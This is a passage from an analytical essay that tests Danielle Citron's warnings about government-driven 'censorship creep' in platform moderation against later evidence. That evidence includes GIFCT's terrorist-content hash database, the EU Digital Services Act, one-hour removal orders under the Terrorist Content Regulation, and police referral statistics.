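| Distinct videos | 90,000 | 78,000 | 79,000 |
| Distinct texts | 200 | 200 | 200 |

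The database contains about six hashes for every distinct item, because users crop and re-edit the same material to avoid detection. It grew by about 123,500 hashes in 2025, while the number of distinct items did not change. The database now also covers manifestos and branded publications, but it still includes only about 200 texts.

### Praise for terrorism, and footage of mass shootings

At the end of 2025, about 92 percent of hashes had a behavioural label, which gives some idea of what the item is. Of those labels, 75.62 percent were for "glorification of terrorist acts", meaning content that praises, condones or celebrates an attack afterwards. Another 16.02 percent were for graphic violence, 6.29 percent for recruitment and instruction, and 2.07 percent for imminent credible threats.

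Most of the database consists of material that American law largely protects. Only the last and smallest category comes close to the *Brandenburg* standard for speech that a state may punish. Glorification is also the loosest of the four terms, and a careless moderator could stretch it to cover a political argument about why an attack happened. The criteria limit this risk because they depend on who produced the material, so an ordinary user's post praising an attack should not qualify. Glorification already made up roughly 78 percent of behavioural labels in 2022, so the category's size is not a result of expansion.

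About 13 percent of hashes relate to particular attacks, and 95 percent of those hashes come from four attacks: Christchurch, Buffalo, a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and a killing in Udaipur, India, that the attackers filmed. But GIFCT's rules for incidents cover "mass violence" as well as terrorism, and members have also used them to share hashes after shootings at a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, in 2023 and a high school in Perry, Iowa, in 2024.

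Citron predicted pressure to include "graphic and violent content of all kinds, not just terrorist imagery", and the database has expanded in that direction by covering a bank shooting, which is very different from Al-Qaida propaganda. But the additions are tiny, with 41 hashes for Perry and three for Louisville out of some 303,000 connected with attacks. Blocking a killer's own livestream also does little harm to public debate, unless the software blocks a news report along with it.

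None of GIFCT's published categories covers protests, pornography or criticism of governments. This is limited evidence against Citron's worst fears, because the companies apply the labels themselves and the public can't inspect the labeled items.

### Did widening make the database fairer?

The original limit had a drawback, because a list of groups tied to Al-Qaida and ISIS leaves out white supremacists, including the man who attacked the Christchurch mosques. In 2021 Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a non-profit consultancy, assessed GIFCT's effects on human rights at GIFCT's request. According to GIFCT's summary, many of the people consulted thought the narrow scope reflected a wider bias in counterterrorism, with too much attention to Islamist material and too little to white supremacist material. In its account of the database, GIFCT says one purpose of the expansion is to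 correct that bias.

This is awkward for Citron, who wanted tight definitions. The tightest definition the database ever had was also the most lopsided.

It is hard to tell whether the expansion corrected the imbalance. In 2022, 96.56 percent of ideology labels were for Islamist extremism and 1.6 percent were for white supremacy. But companies had put ideology labels on only about a thousand hashes, or 0.05 percent of the total, so these percentages are weak evidence about the rest. GIFCT's 2025 statistics on the database don't include a breakdown by ideology.

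### Who can add hashes, and who can press for them

GIFCT grew from four members in 2017 to 39 at the end of 2025. Seven companies joined in 2025, including TikTok, Roblox and the AI developer Anthropic. By November 2026 it had 44 members, according to GIFCT (2026). Applicants must publish transparency reports, handle users' appeals and publicly commit to respecting human rights.

Fewer companies use the database than belong to GIFCT. Twelve services had access in 2022, and the 2025 list includes 23 that use it or are connecting to it. When GIFCT took over management of the database from Meta in 2022, it withdrew access from five companies that had never become members. Members with access can add hashes once they have signed an information-sharing agreement, and GIFCT can now create hashes itself. In 2022 it also prepared to add hashes of links that Tech Against Terrorism had flagged.

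Governments have no access to the database, and GIFCT reported in 2022 that it had received no formal government request for data or access over the previous year. Citron and Llansó, however, were worried about informal requests. Officials do have regular contact with GIFCT, and they made up 18.4 percent of the participants in its working groups for 2022–23. *GIFCT Partners with UK Home Office on File Sharing Report* (Mellea and G., 2026) describes a joint project with the British interior ministry, and only GIFCT members can read the project's full report. None of this shows that an official ever got a video listed, but it does mean that an official who wanted to press for a listing would know whom to ask.

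*Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight*, by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and rights groups, describes a related risk. Ireland's central bank is now a "trusted flagger" under the Digital Services Act, so platforms must give priority to its reports of illegal content, such as scams. When a state body like this supplies material to a shared system, companies have a legal reason to treat it more seriously than a competitor's tip. This example concerns financial fraud, but the same incentive could apply to the terrorism database.

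GIFCT's main reply to the charge of centralised censorship is that each member decides for itself. Members can also leave, as X, a founding member when it was Twitter, did in 2025, saying it wanted to focus on its internal safety work. But X is large enough to run its own system, so its departure is weak evidence of how a small company behaves when the database flags a video and no one is free to watch it. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site that uses the database, is therefore a better test of Llansó's warning than YouTube.

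### What GIFCT does not publish

The best evidence about errors dates from 2022. By then companies had left feedback on 34,014 hashes, or 1.63 percent of the total, and 6 percent of that feedback indicated that the material did not meet the criteria. GIFCT rightly warned against applying this rate to the whole database, since companies don't choose at random which hashes to comment on. It then calculated that the disputed hashes were only about 0.097 percent of all hashes. That figure is misleading as a measure of accuracy, because it counts as correct more than two million hashes on which no second company had commented.

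GIFCT also asked several members to sample hashes they had contributed, so the check was not independent. They reported "no significant quality errors" and a very small number of mistakes, without saying how many. In a separate case, another company's feedback led to the removal of two hashes for a music video that was not violent, graphic or explicit, which shows that harmless material can enter the database.

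The feedback only concerns whether a hash belongs in the database. A hash can be accurate and still lead a platform to delete a news report that uses the same footage. To measure how often that happens, GIFCT would need to know how many matches each company found, how many its staff reviewed, how often they removed the post and how often a user won an appeal. It publishes none of these figures, so nobody can tell whether small companies treat a match as enough reason to remove a post, which is probably the most important concern about the database.

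BSR had asked for something close to this in 2021. Its 47 recommendations included expanding oversight whenever the database's contents expanded, and working with outsiders to develop measures of how companies use the database. GIFCT responded to the first with more detailed statistics, but at the end of 2022 it had left the second for its board to consider. In *Updates to Our Human Rights Policy* (2026), GIFCT promises to assess, track and report the human rights effects of tools including the database.

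People whose content is wrongly added to the database are no better off than Citron expected. Only members can leave feedback on a hash, and a hash isn't linked to the person who made the original content. If a platform removes a user's post, the user can appeal to that platform, but winning the appeal doesn't by itself remove the hash from the database.

In 2024 researchers from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, led a review of the database with member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations. They examined how companies used it, how well the criteria worked, and why so few companies commented on one another's hashes. GIFCT promised to act on their recommendations during 2025. About 2 percent of hashes had feedback at the end of 2024, and the share was about the same a year later.

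## Would her safeguards work, and which have been adopted?

Citron thought laws against censorship creep were unlikely, and that EU officials had no reason to give up informal pressure that had worked so well. She therefore turned to the companies, writing that Silicon Valley "may be our best protection", and asked platforms to adopt her five safeguards voluntarily.

### The five safeguards

Citron wanted platforms to publish precise definitions of hate speech and terrorist material, with examples, and to involve human rights groups and academics in drafting them. Clear definitions might make officials less inclined to push beyond them. In 2011 she and the law professor Helen Norton had suggested definitions based on American law, such as speech that threatens or encourages violence against a traditionally subordinated group. She conceded that these might be too narrow for the EU, but wrote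 that companies should at least hold the Commission to the legal sources that Jourová had named.

The second safeguard covers government referrals, which are requests by officials that a platform remove something under its own terms of service. Officials would have to identify themselves and use a separate channel. The same rules would apply to private groups acting for them. Citron (2017), in *What to Do about the Emerging Threat of Censorship Creep*, gave the example of the twelve groups that tested platforms for the Commission. Moderators would presume that a post should stay up and would explain their decision. If they chose to remove it, a second reviewer would check the decision, and the platform would notify the speaker and offer an appeal. Governments would either be barred from adding hashes to the shared database or be allowed to add them only after several reviews and with senior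 staff's approval.

For the rule about explanations, Citron cites her 2008 article "Technological Due Process", about government agencies that let software decide matters such as who receives welfare benefits. She wanted people to get notice of such decisions and a real chance to contest them, and she argued that officials who have to give reasons are likely to think more carefully. The idea does not transfer perfectly to platforms, because the Constitution requires government agencies to give people due process, while a private platform owes them only what its contract or a statute provides.

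Citron also proposes that platforms report the number, subject and outcome of all government referrals. Her model was Twitter, which disclosed that governments had sent it 716 reports about 5,929 accounts in the second half of 2016. It said it had removed 85 percent of those accounts. Facebook published no comparable figure, and Microsoft did not separate formal requests from informal ones.

Fourth, she proposed ombudsmen with a background in journalism, who would assess government requests and could review everything companies added to the database. Finally, platforms could write different terms of service for different regions, so that European speech norms applied only in Europe.

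### A news video under Citron's rules

Suppose a Belgian journalist posts a report on ISIS recruitment that includes ten seconds of an ISIS video, and a police officer flags it as terrorist propaganda. Under Citron's rules, the officer has to use the government channel, so the moderator knows the request comes from the government. The published definition lists news reporting as an example of permitted material, so the moderator leaves the report up.

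If the moderator mistakes the news report for propaganda, they have to explain the decision in writing, and a second reviewer reads the explanation. The ombudsman can point out the clip's news value. If nobody catches the mistake, the journalist still receives a notice and can appeal. The officer can't add the clip to the shared database, and the platform counts the request in its next transparency report. If one country's law prohibits the clip, the platform can block it only there.

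Citron admitted that the Code of Conduct's 24-hour deadline would make extra reviews difficult and expensive, but thought that good training and a presumption against removal would help. That is plausible, since a reviewer can quickly decide to leave a doubtful post up. As she acknowledged, though, leaving such posts up would also worsen the platform's results in the Commission's tests.

The safeguards leave a bigger gap if no officer complains and the platform's software removes the journalist's report because it matches a hash of the ISIS video. The rules for government requests don't apply, because no government made one. An ombudsman who reviewed the hash would have rightly approved it, because the original video was propaganda. The journalist would have only the ordinary notice and appeal.

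### What the journalist can do now

Platforms' rules are much more public than they were when Citron's article appeared. Facebook released its moderators' internal guidelines shortly afterward, in April 2018, and the Digital Services Act requires platforms to set out their moderation rules in clear language.

The Act also gives users in the EU much of the procedure she wanted. A platform that removes a post must send the user a statement of reasons. The user can complain free of charge to the platform, which can't leave the decision entirely to software. After that, the user can go to an independent dispute body or to court. But the statement doesn't have to name whoever reported the post unless this is strictly necessary, so the journalist may never learn that the police were involved.

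Users have exercised these rights by appealing 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission presents this as a success, and it was one for the people who got their posts or accounts back, but it also means that platforms made nearly 50 million decisions they later withdrew. The reversal rate is weak evidence about the decisions nobody appealed, because people are more likely to complain when they think they have a case.

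Outside review is less reliable. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one dispute body's work on six platforms between April 2025 and March 2026. The body made more than 10,200 decisions, but 72 percent were default decisions for the user because the platform had not supplied the content. When the body could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. The category closest to the journalist's case is removals under rules on dangerous organisations and individuals, where the body overturned 22 of 36. The sample is small and self-selected, but it suggests that the journalist should appeal.

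A user who wins a dispute may still not get the video back, because dispute bodies' decisions are not binding. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where some of them work. Nearly 90 percent of its TikTok cases ended in line with its recommendation, against about 13 percent for Meta's platforms. Decisions can also come too late to help. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, and by then a news report has lost most of its audience.

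The Act departs furthest from Citron's plan in its treatment of official complaints, which she wanted moderators to view more sceptically. The Act gives priority to notices from trusted flaggers, which can include police units if a regulator has certified their expertise. REspect! (2026), a German reporting centre with this status, received 21,813 reports in 2025. It judged 4,677 of the posts to be potentially criminal and passed them to the federal police, and it sent platforms 1,576 notices. A group that works so closely with the police might well fall under Citron's rule for organisations acting on a state's behalf. Platforms don't have to agree with a trusted flagger's notice, but giving it priority is very different from applying a presumption against removal.

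### One-hour orders and informal referrals

The Terrorist Content Regulation, which has applied since June 2022, lets national authorities order any platform or other hosting service operating in the EU to remove terrorist content within one hour. Albus, in *Eyes Shut, Fingers Crossed*, describes it as the first EU law with binding rules on how hosts moderate illegal content. The regulation seems to clearly refute Citron's forecast that the EU would keep to informal pressure, but the record of how authorities use it is less clear-cut.

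As safeguards, the Regulation exempts journalism, education, art and research, and lets users and hosts challenge an order in court. The authorities where the host is based can also review an order from another country and cancel it. But a host must obey an order before objecting to it, and has to tell the user the reasons for the removal only if the user asks.

In January 2026 the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) published a study of the Regulation based on interviews with 62 experts, including police officers, regulators and company staff. FRA found no host or user who had challenged an order in court by the end of 2024. Officials who review foreign orders knew of none that had been cancelled on review. One admitted to not always opening the file, explaining that "it's a matter of trust between states in Europe".

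The definition of terrorist content is also vague in the way that worried Citron, because it includes material that glorifies terrorist acts. Some officials told FRA that their national law had no concept of glorification and that they wouldn't know how to apply it. Others said they acted only on clear cases.

Most police removal requests, called referrals, never become orders. In 2023 EU countries sent 35,164 referrals and 329 orders through Europol's system, or about 107 to one. Irish police issued their first order only in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*.

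Germany publishes the most complete figures. The 2025 figures come from the *Transparency Report as per Article 8 of the Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026) by the Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator that shares enforcement with the federal police. The figures for earlier years also draw on the Bundesnetzagentur's *Transparency Report 2024 on addressing terrorist content online published* (2025) and heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office*.

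| Year | Removal orders | Referrals | Referrals after which the content was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 249 | 7,240 | not given |
| 2024 | 482 | 17,045 | 87.4% |
| 2025 | 245 | 29,792 | 93.2% |

German referrals quadrupled in two years, while the number of orders was the same at the end as at the start. Not all of the referrals could have been orders, because they also cover criminal content unrelated to terrorism. The police usually send a referral first, check after two working days whether the terrorist content is gone, and issue an order if necessary.

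A host that receives a referral therefore knows that an order may follow. Two orders within a year can also lead a regulator to require extra measures against terrorist content, which gives the host another reason to comply early. One outside expert told FRA that the threat of orders and sanctions had "created a lot more 'voluntariness'". Some officials saw this as a benefit of the system. Hosts may also have become better at moderation, and the interviews don't show how much of the change came from that and how much from the threat.

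Citron was wrong that the EU would not legislate, but right that it would keep relying on informal requests. The Commission's original proposal would have regulated these requests, called referrals, as well as removal orders, but legislators dropped that part, so none of the Regulation's safeguards apply to referrals.

Safeguards can catch mistakes. In 2025 the German police received objections to six of their 245 orders and withdrew all six. The Bundesnetzagentur doesn't explain why they were withdrawn, and six cases are too few to estimate an error rate. But a journalist whose video is removed after a referral can't object to the police, because officially the platform made the decision.

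### Who counts the referrals?

Reports like Twitter's from 2016 have not become the norm. FRA found that companies' transparency reports generally leave out referrals or don't separate content that authorities flagged from content the companies found themselves. The Terrorist Content Regulation requires authorities to report their orders but not their referrals, and the Digital Services Act has no separate category for police referrals.

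The German authorities voluntarily report their referrals, so the best public figures now come from the government that sends them. The figures show how often content disappeared, but not which platform removed it or what it was. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) has recommended that the European Commission require both authorities and companies to report referrals. The Commission was due to evaluate the Regulation in 2026, so this safeguard could still become law.

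### An ombudsman or an Oversight Board?

No large platform has hired the kind of ombudsman Citron described. The nearest equivalent is Meta's Oversight Board, set up by the company in 2020, whose members include former judges, academics and journalists. The Board chooses a small number of cases and usually hears them after Meta has acted. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations don't. Citron's ombudsman would see every government request, ideally before a removal, and would also look at the hash database, which the Board does not supervise.

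The Board has handled one case very similar to those Citron had in mind. London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review a drill rap track that they said contained a threat of violence, and Meta removed it. The Board overturned the removal in 2022. According to FRA, the Board found too little evidence of a credible threat and thought Meta should have given more weight to the track's artistic nature. It also recommended that Meta create a standard system for requests from state bodies and publish data on them, both of which Citron had proposed.

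The Board is more independent than an in-house ombudsman, whom the company would pay and could dismiss. It also publishes its reasoning. But it can't help most people whose posts the police report, and an ombudsman could look at far more cases.

### Separate rules for separate regions

Platforms already limit some removals by region. When X receives a valid order under the Terrorist Content Regulation, it withholds the content only in the EU. It did so for three accounts and twelve posts in 2025. Removals under the terms of service normally apply worldwide, so a referral that leads to one can have a wider effect than a legal order.

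Regional terms of service would close that gap, but Citron acknowledges that they have drawbacks. She compares them to laws that force companies to store citizens' data inside the country, which Iran has used to stifle dissent. A platform that had written special rules for Germany would find it harder to claim that it could not do the same for an authoritarian government. Users in different countries would also see different parts of the same conversation.

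Blocking a post only in countries where it is illegal seems a better compromise than letting the strictest influential government set the rules for everyone, at least where a court or authority has given a reason that someone can challenge. It would not help people in those countries, who may need the post most.

### Could voluntary safeguards survive the same threats?

Citron's plan is in tension with the rest of her article. She argues that officials coerced the world's richest platforms into changing their rules, then asks those platforms to adopt rules that will annoy the same officials. If the threat of legislation was enough to make platforms agree to the Code of Conduct, it should also be enough to make them drop a presumption against removal.

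Citron answers that the public supports technology companies when they defend fundamental freedoms. Her example is Apple, which in 2016 refused to help the FBI unlock the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers. Other technology companies backed Apple, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone.

The Apple example is weaker than she suggests. A Pew Research Center survey in February 2016 found that 51 percent of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38 percent thought it should not. Apple was also defending the security of a product its customers had paid for, and it could contest a formal order in an American court. A platform that keeps up a suspected extremist's post has a much less appealing cause, and it has no order to contest if it has received only a warning. Apple itself yielded immediately to pressure over the ICEBlock app.

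Her reply works better for publishing the number of referrals than for a presumption against removal, which would put a company in conflict with officials every day. Publishing the number would be easy, and an official could hardly demand secrecy without seeming to have something to hide. Publication would also give journalists and voters information they could use to object, so the company would not have to resist alone.

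But legal duties are harder for platforms to abandon than promises. The Digital Services Act requires platforms in the EU to provide statements of reasons and appeals, so they can't drop these to please a commissioner. Citron underestimated how much of her procedure legislators would be willing to enact. However, the laws they enacted mainly protect users from platforms and do much less to protect them from officials who pressure platforms.

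### Can appeals govern automated removal?

The legal scholar evelyn douek makes a more basic objection to this kind of procedure in "Content Moderation as Systems Thinking", published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2022. She argues that platforms make most of their important choices in advance, when they write rules, set software thresholds and decide which kinds of error they can tolerate. An appeal may correct one mistake and leave its cause in place. People ask for better hearings, in her view, because they tend to picture a moderator as a judge who decides one post after another. She would rather regulate the system, for instance by separating the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for lobbying and growth.

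The German figures support her. In 2025 hosts removed 10,562 items under the special measures, often including automated filters, that the Terrorist Content Regulation requires of services exposed to terrorist material. The Bundesnetzagentur reports that users complained about 42 of these removals, or about one in 250, and that hosts restored the content in seven cases. Nearly all the other removals may have been correct, but some mistakes may have gone unreported, because people who don't support terrorist groups might also prefer not to draw attention to such a removal.

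Scale is a weak reason to refuse Citron's extra checks on government referrals, though. Twitter's 716 reports in six months averaged about four a day. Even Germany's 29,792 referrals in 2025 averaged about 82 a day, spread across every host the police contacted. A large platform can assign a second reviewer to those, even if it doesn't do so for the millions of posts its software deletes.

The objection is stronger for pressure that doesn't concern a particular post. The European Commission says that 99 percent of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms. Many of those decisions presumably concerned spam and scams, but the figure shows how much depends on platforms' rules and software. An official who persuades a platform to lower the threshold at which its software deletes a post may affect more speech than thousands of referrals would. Citron wanted reports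 on informal censorship in general, but the details she specified cover requests to remove content or add hashes. To expose pressure on rules and software, platforms would have to disclose the changes officials request.
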